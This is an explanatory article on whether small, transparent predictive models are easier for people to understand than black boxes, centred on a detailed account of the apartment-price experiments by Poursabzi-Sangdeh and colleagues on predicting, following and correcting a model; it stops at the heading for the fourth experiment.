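# Whether simple, open models with few features are easier for people to understand and predict than black-box models

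## What makes a model simple or open, and how understanding is measured

A predictive model is a procedure, usually fitted to past records, that turns facts about a case into a prediction, such as the price of an apartment, a diagnosis, or the chance that a defendant will be arrested again. Each input fact is called a feature. Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies how well people can understand such models. Researchers in the field often assume that a model with few features and visible workings is easier to understand than a large or hidden one. Many also assume that people who understand a model will use it better.

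Both assumptions matter to anyone who has to rely on a model, contest it or correct it. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated the customer's credit too low. The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Automated credit assessment* (2025), held that the customer must be able to understand which personal data were used in the decision and how. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, but telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result might be. In the United States, judges use COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of rearrest. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that the score does not include the seriousness of the current charge. Judges are supposed to allow for that themselves,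 and Rudin suspects that many do not know this.

### Openness and size

A glass-box model is one whose full calculation people can see and read. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, use the term for models designed for people to understand. Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. Deep neural networks tend to be black boxes because they are so complicated. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but its documentation suggests that outsiders could read the model if the company published it.

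A model's size is separate from its openness. A sparse model has few parts: few features, few rules or few non-zero weights (a weight is the number by which a model multiplies a feature). A linear model with ten thousand published weights is open but too large for a person to follow, while a lender may decide every application with a few rules and keep them as a trade secret. Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, designed a method for such lenders. Suppose one rule refuses everyone with an income under 5,000. Using the method, the lender may tell a 20-year-old that it refuses people with an income under 5,000 who are aged 20 or less. This is true and reveals little of the model, but the applicant may wrongly conclude that turning 21 would help. Zhong and colleagues would attach a notice that other reasons for refusal may exist, but that only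 partly guards against the mistake.

An experimenter can vary a model's openness and its number of features independently. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues showed people a model with either two or eight features, and with its weights either visible or hidden.

### Four kinds of readable model

A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Take an invented one for apartment prices, with two features:

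price = $50,000 + $900 × floor area in square feet + $150,000 × number of bathrooms

For an 800-square-foot apartment with one bathroom, the model adds $720,000 for the floor area and $150,000 for the bathroom to the starting $50,000. The prediction is $920,000, which a person can work out by hand.

A decision tree replaces the sum with a series of questions. For example, a tree might predict $600,000 for any apartment under 700 square feet. For the rest, it predicts $1,200,000 if there is more than one bathroom and $900,000 if there is not. Each end point is called a leaf, and this tree has three. It predicts $900,000 for the 800-square-foot apartment, and would predict the same for a 2,000-square-foot apartment with one bathroom.

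A decision set is a collection of independent if-then rules, so their order does not matter. *Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016) gives a medical example in which one rule predicts lung cancer for smokers aged 50 or over with a respiratory illness, and another predicts depression for patients who are at risk of it and have had it before. In a decision list, the rules are joined by "else", so the third rule applies only when the first two do not, and a reader who skips ahead to it will misread it.

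Because the rules are independent, a patient may match none of them, or match two that disagree. Lakkaraju and colleagues then use a default label or a tie-break. This happened for 14% to 22% of cases in their experiments, though they describe it as infrequent, and for those cases a reader needs more than the rules. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, add that the method limits overlap only among cases in the data, so new cases can still fall under conflicting rules.

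A generalized additive model keeps the adding-up of the linear model but lets each feature follow a curve:

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + ...

Here x₁ is the value of the first feature, and f₁ is the curve that turns it into a contribution. Nori and colleagues treat each curve as a lookup table. The table for floor area might give $400,000 at 500 square feet, $700,000 at 800 and $1,000,000 at 1,500, so each extra square foot adds less in a large apartment. The reader looks up one number per feature and adds them to any fixed starting amount. For yes-or-no predictions, a last step converts the total into a probability. Some versions also include terms for pairs of features, so a single curve no longer shows the whole effect of a feature that appears in a pair.

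The number of features can understate how much a person must read to understand a model. In *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025) prepared 92 similarly accurate versions of an additive model that forecasts demand for shared bicycles. None used more than five features, but the maximum number of steps in a curve ranged from 8 to 256.

### Keeping a model small

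A fitting procedure with no restraint will tend to add parts for as long as each one trims a little error from the training data. Designers hold it back by charging a price for size. Rudin writes the aim as finding the model f that minimizes

share of training cases misclassified + λ × size(f)

where size counts the parts and λ (lambda) is the amount of error the designer will accept to be rid of one part. At λ = 0.01, a rule earns its place only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2019) counts leaves. In a linear model, the designer can count the features whose weights are not zero.

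Suppose, for illustration, that predicting the commonest outcome for everybody gets 40% of cases wrong, and that the best models with two, three and eight rules get 12%, 10.5% and 9% wrong. The totals to compare are these:

| Rules | Error | Total at λ = 0.002 | Total at λ = 0.01 | Total at λ = 0.02 | Total at λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.120 | 0.124 | 0.140 | 0.160 | 0.520 |
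| 3 | 0.105 | 0.111 | 0.135 | 0.165 | 0.705 |
| 8 | 0.090 | 0.106 | 0.170 | 0.250 | 1.690 |

The model with the lowest total has eight rules when the penalty λ is 0.002, three when it is 0.01, two when it is 0.02 and none when it is 0.2. *Computing Optimal Decision Sets with SAT* (2020) warns that too high a penalty can produce a model with no rules.

The formula measures properties of the model, not how well a reader understands it. Lakkaraju and colleagues count rules and also favour short ones that seldom overlap, but these are still properties of the model. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, ran 16 interpretable methods across 216 datasets and used sparsity and tree size as stand-ins for interpretability, because much of interpretability depends on human judgement. That is reasonable for a benchmark of that scale, but it doesn't show whether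 people find the smaller models easier to understand, or by how much.

### The case for glass boxes

People usually expect small models to be easier to understand because of simulatability, which is how well a person can work out a model's output for a given input. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, defined this strictly. A person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and go through every calculation that leads to the prediction in reasonable time. A person can easily do this with the two-feature price formula.

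Lipton argued that linear models and trees with enough features, rules or levels can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. He also noted that a large model may need little work to make one prediction. A balanced tree with 1,024 leaves reaches any prediction in ten yes-or-no questions, so a person could easily trace a single case without understanding the whole tree. A person could also calculate a linear model's prediction without understanding its weights. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity.

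People who have only a black box can use a post-hoc explanation, an account of the model's behaviour produced after training and separate from the model's own calculation. Often it is a surrogate, a simple model fitted to imitate the complex one. The popular method LIME, for instance, tries many variations on one input, records the black box's outputs and fits a small linear model to them. The surrogate can look just like a glass box, with a few features and their weights, but the black box does not compute its predictions from those weights as a glass box would.

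Rudin argues against relying on such explanations for serious decisions, first because a surrogate cannot match the black box everywhere. If it did, nobody would need the black box. A surrogate that agrees with the black box on 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%, and the reader cannot tell which those are. Even if all its outputs matched, it could give a defendant a false reason for a prediction. For example, it might reproduce a rearrest model's predictions by using race, although the model itself uses only age and criminal history, which correlate with race. Rudin thinks the news organization ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model to COMPAS and concluded that the score depended on race.

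Rudin recommends using a transparent model from the start. One of her example models predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, though people disagree about whether simple models lose accuracy elsewhere. A short model also has fewer entries to mistype. Rudin estimates that if each of 130 entries has a 1% chance of a typing mistake, more than half of all forms will contain one. If the mistakes are independent, the figure is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%.

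This is a strong argument about faithfulness but a weaker one about understanding, because a faithful display can still mislead. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev raise this problem with decision trees. For example, a lender's tree might first check whether the applicant has a job and then, on both branches, refuse anyone with heavy debts. An employed applicant who is refused and reads the path will find two conditions, a job and heavy debts, although the job made no difference. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev show that a path can contain any number of these unnecessary conditions, and they doubt that people can usually remove them by eye. Even for a transparent model, they would have software compute a sufficient reason, a set of conditions that guarantees the decision and from which none can be dropped.

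### Predicting, following, correcting and liking

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, complained that researchers mostly judged interpretability by "you'll know it when you see it". They wanted tests on people, ideally experts doing their real work, such as doctors making diagnoses, and otherwise lay people doing a simplified version. A measure like sparsity could replace these tests only after human experiments had validated it.

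The tasks they proposed for the simplified tests include two that researchers still use. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation, which may be the model itself, and predicts the output. For the apartment above, the right answer is $920,000. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and says what change to the input would produce a different one. Raising the predicted price by $80,000, to $1 million, would take about 89 more square feet. Adding a second bathroom would raise it too far, to $1,070,000.

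*Rules or Weights?* (2026) uses this version of the counterfactual task. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) instead gave people changed inputs and asked for the new output, which was easier to run on a large scale. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) also defines the task this way for explanations of language models. People must search for a change in the first version but only recalculate the output in the second, so scores from one version do not apply to the other.

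Simulation scores can also overstate how much an explanation helps people understand a model. If the explanation shows the model's output, people can simply copy it, and if the model is usually right, they can score well by guessing the correct answer without considering the model. Hase and Bansal therefore tested forward simulation on different cases from the ones explained, and balanced the cases by whether the model was right or wrong.

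Even a clean score measures only one of the things people do with a model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues treat interpretability as a property that can't be measured directly, so they measure separate behaviours. Suppose a participant guesses that the price model will predict $900,000, and it predicts $920,000. The simulation error is $20,000. If the participant's own final estimate of the price is $850,000, the deviation is $70,000, the difference between that estimate and the model's prediction. A small deviation means that the person followed the model closely. Weight of advice also measures how closely people follow the model, but it is calculated using an additional estimate made before they see the prediction. Someone who moves from $800,000 to $860,000 after seeing a prediction of $920,000 has closed half the gap, which gives a weight of 0.5.

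Neither number measures whether it was wise to follow the model. The participant who chose $850,000 over the model's $920,000 would have done better to follow the model if the apartment sold for $930,000. But if it sold for $840,000, the participant's choice corrected most of the model's error, and staying at $920,000 would have been over-reliance, which means following a model when it is wrong.

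Liking an explanation is also different from understanding the model. Hase and Bansal found no sign that participants' ratings of an explanation predicted how much it helped them with counterfactual simulation. A combination of several methods received some of the highest ratings but did not clearly improve participants' predictions. The study had 32 students, so it could have missed a weak link, but it is reason enough to test understanding rather than rely on satisfaction. The same caution applies to plausibility, which is how readily people accept a rule as convincing, whether or not it is accurate.

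People who become better at predicting a model may not become better at correcting it. Before their first experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues made no prediction about which presentation would help people catch the model's errors. Understanding a calculation may help someone see where it goes wrong, but it may also make them more willing to follow it and accept the error.

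## The apartment price experiments: predicting and following a model

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether people do better with small, open models by asking them to price apartments with a model's help. They ran four experiments with 3,800 participants in all. In the first three they measured how closely people followed the model, and in the first two they also measured how well people could predict its prices. All three used ten apartments with ordinary layouts and two with odd layouts that the model overpriced. The results on predicting and following come from the ordinary ten.

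The researchers preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses and main tests before collecting data so that they could not later pick whichever comparison came out best. They expected people to predict an open two-feature model most accurately, and to follow it more closely than a hidden eight-feature one. "Manipulating" in the paper's title means deliberately changing factors such as the number of features or whether the model is open, and recording how people respond, not deceiving them.

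### One set of predictions, shown in four ways

The apartments came from sales on the Upper West Side of New York City between 2013 and 2015. Participants saw eight facts about each one: bedrooms, bathrooms, floor area, total rooms, days on the market, maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school. The two-feature model used only bathrooms and floor area, the two that best predict the price:

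price = $350,000 × number of bathrooms + $1,000 × floor area in square feet − $260,000

For the eight-feature model, the researchers kept these three numbers and fitted weights for the other six features. The predictions they published for each apartment are enough to work out those six weights. This is the full sum for a one-bedroom apartment that sold for $925,000:

| Feature | Value | Weight | Contribution |
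|---|---|---|---|
| Bathrooms | 1 | $350,000 | $350,000 |
| Floor area (sq ft) | 925 | $1,000 | $925,000 |
| Bedrooms | 1 | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Total rooms | 3 | −$25,000 | −$75,000 |
| Days on the market | 80 | −$200 | −$16,000 |
| Maintenance fee ($) | 954 | −$110 | −$104,940 |
| Miles to the subway | 0.173 | $100,000 | $17,300 |
| Miles to a school | 0.312 | $100,000 | $31,200 |
| Fixed adjustment | | | −$260,000 |
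| **Prediction** | | | **$957,560** |

The two-feature model predicts $1,015,000 for the same apartment. Participants saw every prediction rounded to the nearest $100,000, so both models' predictions appeared as $1.0 million. The researchers chose only ordinary apartments for which the two rounded predictions agreed. Everyone therefore saw the same apartments with the same predictions, and the only differences were whether the model had two features or eight and whether its weights were visible.

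The researchers randomly assigned people to the presentations, and the models were almost equally accurate, each explaining 82% of the variation in prices. Any difference in how the groups behaved could therefore come only from the presentation or from chance. In most real comparisons between a small model and a large one, the models also make different predictions, so people might follow the larger one more closely because they noticed it was more accurate.

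The model could predict poorly even for an apartment with an ordinary layout. The researchers drew 5,000 random sets of ten apartments to find out how large the model's errors usually were, then chose test apartments with errors of about that size. One of the ten test apartments sold for $2.53 million, but the model's displayed prediction was $2.0 million.

### What the participants did

For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 1,250 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They gave 248 people the open two-feature model, 247 the open eight-feature model, 247 the hidden two-feature model and 256 the hidden eight-feature model. The remaining 252 had no model and served as a baseline for whether having one helped. Everyone received $2.50, regardless of how well they did.

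People with an open model read a plain-English explanation of its sum. Before they could start, everyone with a model also had to answer a question about how many features it used. They then practised on ten apartments. For each, they saw the model's prediction, estimated the selling price and learned the actual price.

In the test, participants no longer learned the actual prices. They looked at a new apartment and guessed what the model would predict. They then saw its prediction, rated their confidence in it, and estimated the price themselves. The baseline group only estimated prices.

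Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues write m for the model's prediction, u_m for the participant's guess of that prediction, u_a for the participant's own estimate and a for the actual price. Three measures follow, each a distance in dollars that ignores direction:

simulation error = |m − u_m|

deviation = |m − u_a|

prediction error = |a − u_a|

Simulation error and deviation are as before. Prediction error measures how accurate the participant's own estimate was, so someone who estimates $850,000 for the $925,000 apartment has a prediction error of $75,000. These were the averages in the first experiment:

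| Presentation | Simulation error | Deviation | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, two features | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Open, eight features | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Hidden, two features | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Hidden, eight features | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

### Predicting the model

As the researchers expected, people with the open two-feature model predicted it best. The difference from the other three groups was too large to plausibly be due to chance (t(994) = −12.06, p < 0.001).

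Seeing the model's weights did not always help people predict its output. With two features, people who could see the weights had a simulation error $74,000 lower than people who could not, but with eight features, those who could see them had an error $22,000 higher. This difference in the effect of seeing the weights was statistically significant (F(1, 994) = 41.48, p < 0.001). Using two features instead of eight reduced the error by $129,000 when the weights were visible and by $33,000 when they were hidden.

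There was also a smaller gain when the weights were hidden. These participants could not do the sum, but they knew how many features the model used, which seems to have helped them ignore some of the information on the screen.

Even the best group's predictions of the model's output were off by an average of $132,000, about 11% of the average selling price of $1.2 million. Anyone who applied the two-feature formula correctly would have been within $50,000 of the displayed prediction, the most that rounding could add. Many participants must have estimated the answer by eye or made arithmetic mistakes. The two-feature formula easily meets Lipton's strict definition of simulatability, but people may not do the calculation even when they are able to.

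### Following the model

The results did not support the expectation that people would follow the open two-feature model more closely. People's final price estimates differed from the model's predictions by an average of $155,000 with the open two-feature model and $151,000 with the hidden eight-feature model. If presentation made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about half the time (t(994) = 0.67, p = 0.5).

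The two groups may still have behaved slightly differently. The researchers had planned for enough participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of $50,000, but the test they reported implies that the true gap is unlikely to be much more than $20,000 in either direction, which is less than 2% of the average price. If a small open model does make people follow it more closely in this task, the effect is slight.

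The comparison between the open two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one changes two factors at once. Averaging over the number of features, people's final price estimates were about $12,000 further from the model's predictions when the model was open than when it was hidden, and chance would produce a gap that large less than 2% of the time (p = 0.016). Estimates were about $8,000 closer with two-feature models than with eight-feature models, which could easily be chance (p = 0.14). These two differences partly cancel out in the comparison. Neither was among the preregistered hypotheses, and both are tiny compared with the price of an apartment. Still, the difference for openness runs against the common assumption that people will follow a model more closely if they can see how it works.

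Participants would have made better estimates if they had followed the model more closely. All four groups with a model did much better than the baseline group (t(1245) = 15.28, p < 0.001), with average errors of $232,000 to $248,000 against $331,000. But based on the published prices, anyone who had copied all ten displayed predictions would have been off by only $165,000 on average. Participants lost much of the model's advantage by adjusting its predictions, whether or not they could see how the model worked.

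This holds only on average. For the apartment that sold for $2.53 million, someone who estimated $2.3 million, $300,000 above the displayed prediction, was much closer to the true price than the prediction was.

Participants' stated confidence in the model also did not match their behavior. In the first experiment, people with the open two-feature model rated their confidence in its predictions a quarter of a point higher, on a five-point scale, than people with the hidden eight-feature model. This small difference was unlikely to be chance (t(994) = 4.27, p < 0.001), but there was no corresponding difference in their estimates. In an early draft, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues called a small deviation "trust". In the published version they write only about following, which better describes what they measured, because a person may follow a model without trusting it much, or express confidence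 in it and then choose another price.

### The same test at ordinary prices

New York prices might have confused people who lived elsewhere and made it hard for them to judge the model. For the second experiment, the researchers therefore divided the prices and maintenance fees by ten, which brought them close to median US prices, and adjusted the models to match. They recruited 750 new people, about 150 for each of the five groups.

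Almost all the results were about a tenth of their former size. The average simulation error was $12,000 with the open two-feature model, compared with $26,000 with the open eight-feature model, $20,000 with the hidden two-feature model and $22,000 with the hidden eight-feature model. The advantage of the open two-feature model was again statistically significant (t(594) = −10.41, p < 0.001). People followed the open two-feature model no more closely than the hidden eight-feature model, with an average deviation of $14,000 in both groups (t(594) = 0.49, p = 0.626).

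The small difference in stated confidence found in one experiment did not appear in a nearly identical one (p = 0.303), so it is safest to assume that the presentation hardly affected people's confidence.

### Why the open eight-feature model did worst

People with the open eight-feature model had the most information, including everything they needed to calculate each prediction exactly. In both experiments they had the highest average simulation error, deviation and prediction error of the four groups with a model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not planned to compare this group with the other three, and did so only after seeing the results of later work. The differences were statistically significant on all three measures in both experiments, but they varied greatly in size:

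| Measure | Gap between the worst and best group, New York prices | Test of open eight-feature group against the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation error | $129,000 | t(994) = 7.96, p < 0.001 |
| Deviation | $20,000 | t(994) = 2.37, p = 0.018 |
| Prediction error | $16,000 | t(994) = 2.68, p = 0.007 |

The researchers note that $16,000 is only about 1% of the average price. At ordinary US prices, the corresponding gap was $4,000, or about 3%. The evidence that people struggle to predict such a model is strong, but the harm to their own estimates was small.

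The researchers' preferred explanation is visual information overload, in which people see so many numbers at once that they miss some. They distinguish this from the strain of holding numbers in memory, although someone adding up eight products in their head would probably feel that strain too.

The weights may also have put people off. The negative weight on total rooms means that an extra room lowers the predicted price by $25,000 if everything else stays the same. The researchers explain that this weight allows for the fact that apartments with more rooms tend to have more bedrooms and bathrooms. An extra bedroom presumably counts as a room too, so it adds $90,000 minus $25,000, or $65,000. A participant who did not work this out might well have thought the model was faulty. The distance weights look just as odd, since the predicted price rises by $100,000 for each mile from the subway.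 All the apartments were within a quarter of a mile of a station, so this never added more than about $23,000, but a participant would see the weight before working out how little it mattered.

Participants may have followed the model less because they disbelieved these weights, rather than because it had too many features. In that case, they were judging the model by what they read, as people shown a model's weights are supposed to do. A model with eight weights that all pointed in the expected direction could separate the two explanations, but the experiments did not include one.

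### First estimates and the weight of advice

Deviation has a weakness as a measure of influence. Two people may both finish $50,000 from the model's prediction, one because she changed her mind after seeing it and the other because he had the same price in mind all along. For the third experiment, the researchers therefore added weight of advice, which requires an estimate from before the participant sees the prediction (u₁) and another from afterwards (u₂):

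weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

A person who adopts the prediction scores 1 and a person who ignores it scores 0. The score is undefined when the first estimate already equals the prediction, so the researchers excluded those cases. The score also doesn't reflect the direction of the change. Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and lowers their estimate to $700,000 scores 0.5 (100,000 / 200,000), the same as someone who raises it to $900,000.

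A small pilot study showed that the timing of the first estimate matters. Participants estimated an apartment's price, saw the model and its prediction, revised their estimate and went on to the next apartment. The researchers assumed that first estimates would be similar in every group, since nobody had yet seen the prediction for that apartment. But people with the open two-feature model made first estimates closer to the model's upcoming prediction than other people did (t(239) = −3.42, p < 0.001). The researchers suspect that these participants had learned the weights from earlier apartments and were using them, $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, to make their own estimates.

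If participants had learned the model's weights before making their first estimates, weight of advice would have understated the model's influence. For example, if the model's displayed prediction for a 1,240-square-foot apartment with two bathrooms was $1.7 million, a participant who had learned the weights might start at $1.6 million and stay there. Their weight of advice would be 0, even though the model had largely determined their estimate. Another participant who started at $1.3 million and moved to $1.5 million would score 0.5.

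The pilot result shows a benefit that neither deviation nor weight of advice is designed to detect. People can learn from a small open model and apply what they learned to the next case. Whether this helps them depends on what they learned. These weights worked reasonably well for ordinary apartments, but people who use them from memory also repeat the model's errors.

In the full experiment, the researchers collected first estimates for all twelve apartments before mentioning any model. Participants then went through the apartments again, seeing their first estimate and then the model's prediction before giving a final estimate. They weren't asked to guess what the model would predict. The researchers recruited 1,000 new people, paid them $1.50 each and excluded one who reported technical problems.

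They also replaced the no-model group with a "human expert" group of 197 people. These participants saw exactly what people with the hidden eight-feature model saw, except that the label attributed the predictions to a human expert. The averages were as follows:

| Presentation | Deviation | Weight of advice |
|---|---|---|
| Open, two features | $123,000 | 0.64 |
| Open, eight features | $125,000 | 0.64 |
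| Hidden, two features | $142,000 | 0.55 |
| Hidden, eight features | $131,000 | 0.60 |
| "Human expert" | $127,000 | 0.61 |

On average, people closed more than half the gap between their first estimate and the model's prediction. The open two-feature model again had no significant advantage over the hidden eight-feature one in weight of advice (p = 0.205) or deviation (p = 0.384). A true difference of about 0.1 in weight of advice would still be compatible with the data.

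In the third experiment, averaging over the number of features, people with an open model gave its predictions more weight than people with a black-box model did (p = 0.001), and their final estimates were about $12,000 closer to those predictions (p = 0.041). In the first experiment, the final estimates of people with an open model were about $12,000 further away. The experiments therefore do not support a general claim that openness makes people follow a model more, or less. Differences in procedure might explain the reversal. For instance, participants in the first experiment gave their final estimate with their guess of the model's prediction still on the screen, while those in the third saw their own first estimate. The researchers did not test this explanation for ordinary apartments.

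The open eight-feature model tied for the highest weight of advice in this experiment, which counts against the idea that an open model with many features generally discourages people from following it. The third experiment did not include the simulation task, so it does not change the poor simulation results from the first two.

### The human expert

Participants followed predictions attributed to a "human expert" about as closely as those of the hidden eight-feature model, measured by deviation (p = 0.655) and by weight of advice (p = 0.704). In earlier experiments by Jennifer Logg, people who knew nothing about the quality of a prediction followed it more closely when they believed it came from a computer.

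Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that their participants behaved differently because they gained experience with the predictions over twelve apartments. This is possible, but the experience was limited. Participants learned actual prices only for three practice apartments, before they saw any predictions from the model or the expert. After that, they could compare the predictions with their own estimates but not with the actual prices. They may have judged the advice by whether it seemed reasonable, in which case it would matter less whether they were told it came from a model or an expert.

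### Limits of the design

All four presentations in the apartment experiments showed identical predictions, which makes the comparison clean but removes a choice that designers often face. In image recognition and language processing, larger models tend to be more accurate than simple ones, so a designer has to weigh the accuracy lost by using a simple model against any gain in understanding. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues note that people may be more willing to adopt a small model. Since all four presentations improved people's estimates by similar amounts, that willingness could matter a great deal, but the experiments did not measure it.

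The black-box models in these experiments were linear formulas with their weights hidden. The researchers argue that they can still represent any black box, including a deep neural network, because participants had no reason to think the hidden calculation was simple. This argument is persuasive for following a model, which depends on what people believe about it, but less so for predicting its output. After ten practice apartments, people could form a rough idea of how a linear model responds to floor area, and a network with more irregular behaviour might be much harder to predict. The experiments may therefore understate the advantage of a small open model over a real black box.

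All participants could see all eight features, even when the model used only two, so they could have relevant information that the model lacked. Decision researchers call this the broken leg problem, after a story about a model that is very good at predicting whether people will go to the cinema each week. If you know that someone has just broken a leg, you should ignore the model's prediction for that person. Many real users also have information that their model doesn't use. A radiologist, for example, can examine a whole mammogram, while a simple risk model may use only the patient's age and a few facts about the tumour.

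In the apartment task, though, the six additional features hardly improved the model's accuracy, and participants did not know that. Some may have distrusted the two-feature model for ignoring bedrooms or the maintenance fee, and the researchers think people might have viewed it differently if they had known how little the extra features added. They also wonder whether bedrooms and bathrooms would have seemed a more natural pair of features than bathrooms and floor area. People did not follow the small model more closely, possibly because of what it left out, and this reaction could have hidden a gain from its simplicity.

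The participants were lay people who did a short task once for a fixed fee. An estate agent who used the same model every day would have more reason to learn its weights and more chances to see it succeed or fail. The researchers chose lay people because such people may use these models or be affected by them, but they expect that results could differ with experts, other kinds of model and other subject areas. The experiments recorded people's answers but not their reasoning, so explanations such as overload or disbelief in the weights remain guesses.

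Participants in all three experiments priced the same ten ordinary apartments. This reduced random variation, making differences between groups easier to detect. It also means the replications are stronger evidence that the results hold for new people than that they hold for new apartments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues have published their data and code, so other researchers can rerun every test and check how much the results depend on particular apartments.

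## The apartment price experiments: noticing the model's mistakes

When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed their first experiment, they expected a visible formula to help people notice when a model goes wrong, although they preregistered only that the groups would differ. They tested this with the two oddly laid-out apartments at the end of each session. They counted a large gap between the model's prediction and a participant's own estimate as a sign that the participant had noticed the mistake and corrected for it. Participants could notice and correct for a mistake without knowing why the model had made it.

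### A weak spot in the formula

The researchers found the model's weakness by reading its weights. The formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however many bedrooms the apartment has. This presumably causes little error for most apartments, where extra bathrooms tend to come with extra bedrooms. But if the floor area stays the same, a new bathroom takes space from the other rooms, and the predicted price still rises by $350,000. The researchers say this would have been harder to find in a black box.

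They used it to invent an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet, which they called apartment 12. The two-feature model prices it like this:

3 × $350,000 + 726 × $1,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000

With one bathroom, the prediction would be $816,000. The eight-feature model predicts $1,475,960, so participants with either model saw $1.5 million.

The researchers would have preferred real apartments for which both models made the same large mistake, but their data contained none. They therefore paired apartment 12 with a real one, apartment 11, and later invented a third that was even odder:

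| Apartment | Bedrooms | Bathrooms | Square feet | Two-feature prediction | Eight-feature prediction | Selling price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 | 2 | 750 | $1,190,000 | $1,099,550 | $649,000 |
| 12 | 1 | 3 | 726 | $1,516,000 | $1,475,960 | None (invented) |
| Fourth experiment only | 1 | 3 | 350 | $1,140,000 | $1,115,300 | None (invented) |

Apartment 11 has a true price, but the two-feature model predicted $1.2 million for it and the eight-feature model predicted $1.1 million, so people's responses to it can't be used to tell whether the number of features mattered. Responses to apartment 12 can be used for that comparison, but it has no true price, so there is no way to know how large a correction would have been right.

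The researchers were confident that $1.5 million was too much, and their other data support this. Apartment 11 is slightly larger than apartment 12 and sold for less than $750,000. Two one-bedroom, one-bathroom apartments of 750 and 788 square feet sold for $849,000 and $1,170,000.

### People with open models corrected less

In the first experiment, every group with a model gave higher estimates for both odd apartments than the group without one. The researchers suspect anchoring, in which people's estimates move towards a number they have just seen. For apartment 11, people with a model made smaller errors than the model did but larger errors than people without one (t(1245) = −7.99, p < 0.001). On ordinary apartments, having a model made people more accurate.

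People with an open model stayed closer to the inflated prediction for apartment 12 than people with a hidden one (F(1, 994) = 8.81, p = 0.003). The published test implies an average difference of about $37,000, or 2.5% of the prediction. The open two-feature group barely corrected the prediction on average, with a mean estimate of $1.48 million.

For apartment 11, the four groups did not differ significantly in how far their final estimates were from the model's prediction (F(3, 994) = 1.03, p = 0.379). But the estimates of people with an open model were further from the actual selling price than those of people with a black-box model (F(1, 994) = 31.98, p < 0.001).

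These results are compatible, because moving away from a prediction that is too high brings a person closer to the true price only when the estimate lies between the two. Suppose two people see the prediction of $1.2 million, and one estimates $1.0 million and the other $1.4 million. Both deviate by $200,000, but the first is $351,000 above the selling price and the second is $751,000 above it. Judged by deviation alone, both are equally good corrections, although the second person has made the model's mistake worse. Some participants' estimates must have fallen outside the range between the selling price and the prediction, or the two measures would have agreed. Prediction error is the better measure for apartment 11, and by that measure openness did harm.

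In the second experiment, with prices divided by ten, the researchers preregistered the surprising result as a prediction. They expected people with an open model to correct it less, and the difference to be greater for apartment 12 than for apartment 11. For apartment 12, the open groups again stayed closer to the model's prediction (t(594) = −4.16, p < 0.001), by about $7,000 on a displayed prediction of $150,000. The open two-feature group's average estimate was $146,000. For apartment 11, the difference in deviation fell just short of significance (t(594) = −1.82, p = 0.069), but prediction error was again higher with an open model (F(1, 594) = 7.16, p = 0.008). The researchers suggest that two bathrooms in a one-bedroom apartment may not be strange enough to produce a clear difference in deviation.

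### Why the difference disappeared

In the third experiment, people with open models corrected the model about as much as people with hidden models did. The difference in deviation was not significant for apartment 11 (p = 0.337) or apartment 12 (p = 0.847). The apartments and predictions were the same as before, but participants now priced all twelve apartments before they heard of any model, and they no longer guessed what the model would predict.

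Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues proposed two causes that might work together. One is information overload, in which someone looking at a screen full of weights may fail to notice that an apartment has three bathrooms and one bedroom. In the third experiment, participants had already studied each apartment without seeing the weights, so they had a better chance of spotting the odd layout.

The other is anchoring on one's own guess of the model's prediction, which stayed on the screen in the first two experiments. Suppose one participant uses the weights to work out that the model will predict about $1.5 million for apartment 12. She is right, so she sees two matching numbers when she sets her own price. Another participant cannot see the weights and wrongly guesses $900,000, assuming that the model will allow for the cramped layout. Seeing that lower number may pull his own price down, closer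 to the right one. The researchers found that participants who could not see the weights tended to guess too low for the odd apartments, apparently because they assumed the model would account for the layout.

On this account, being good at predicting the model made people worse at correcting its mistakes. The third experiment removed this disadvantage by showing participants their own first estimate of the price instead of a guess about the model's prediction.

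### The fourth experiment

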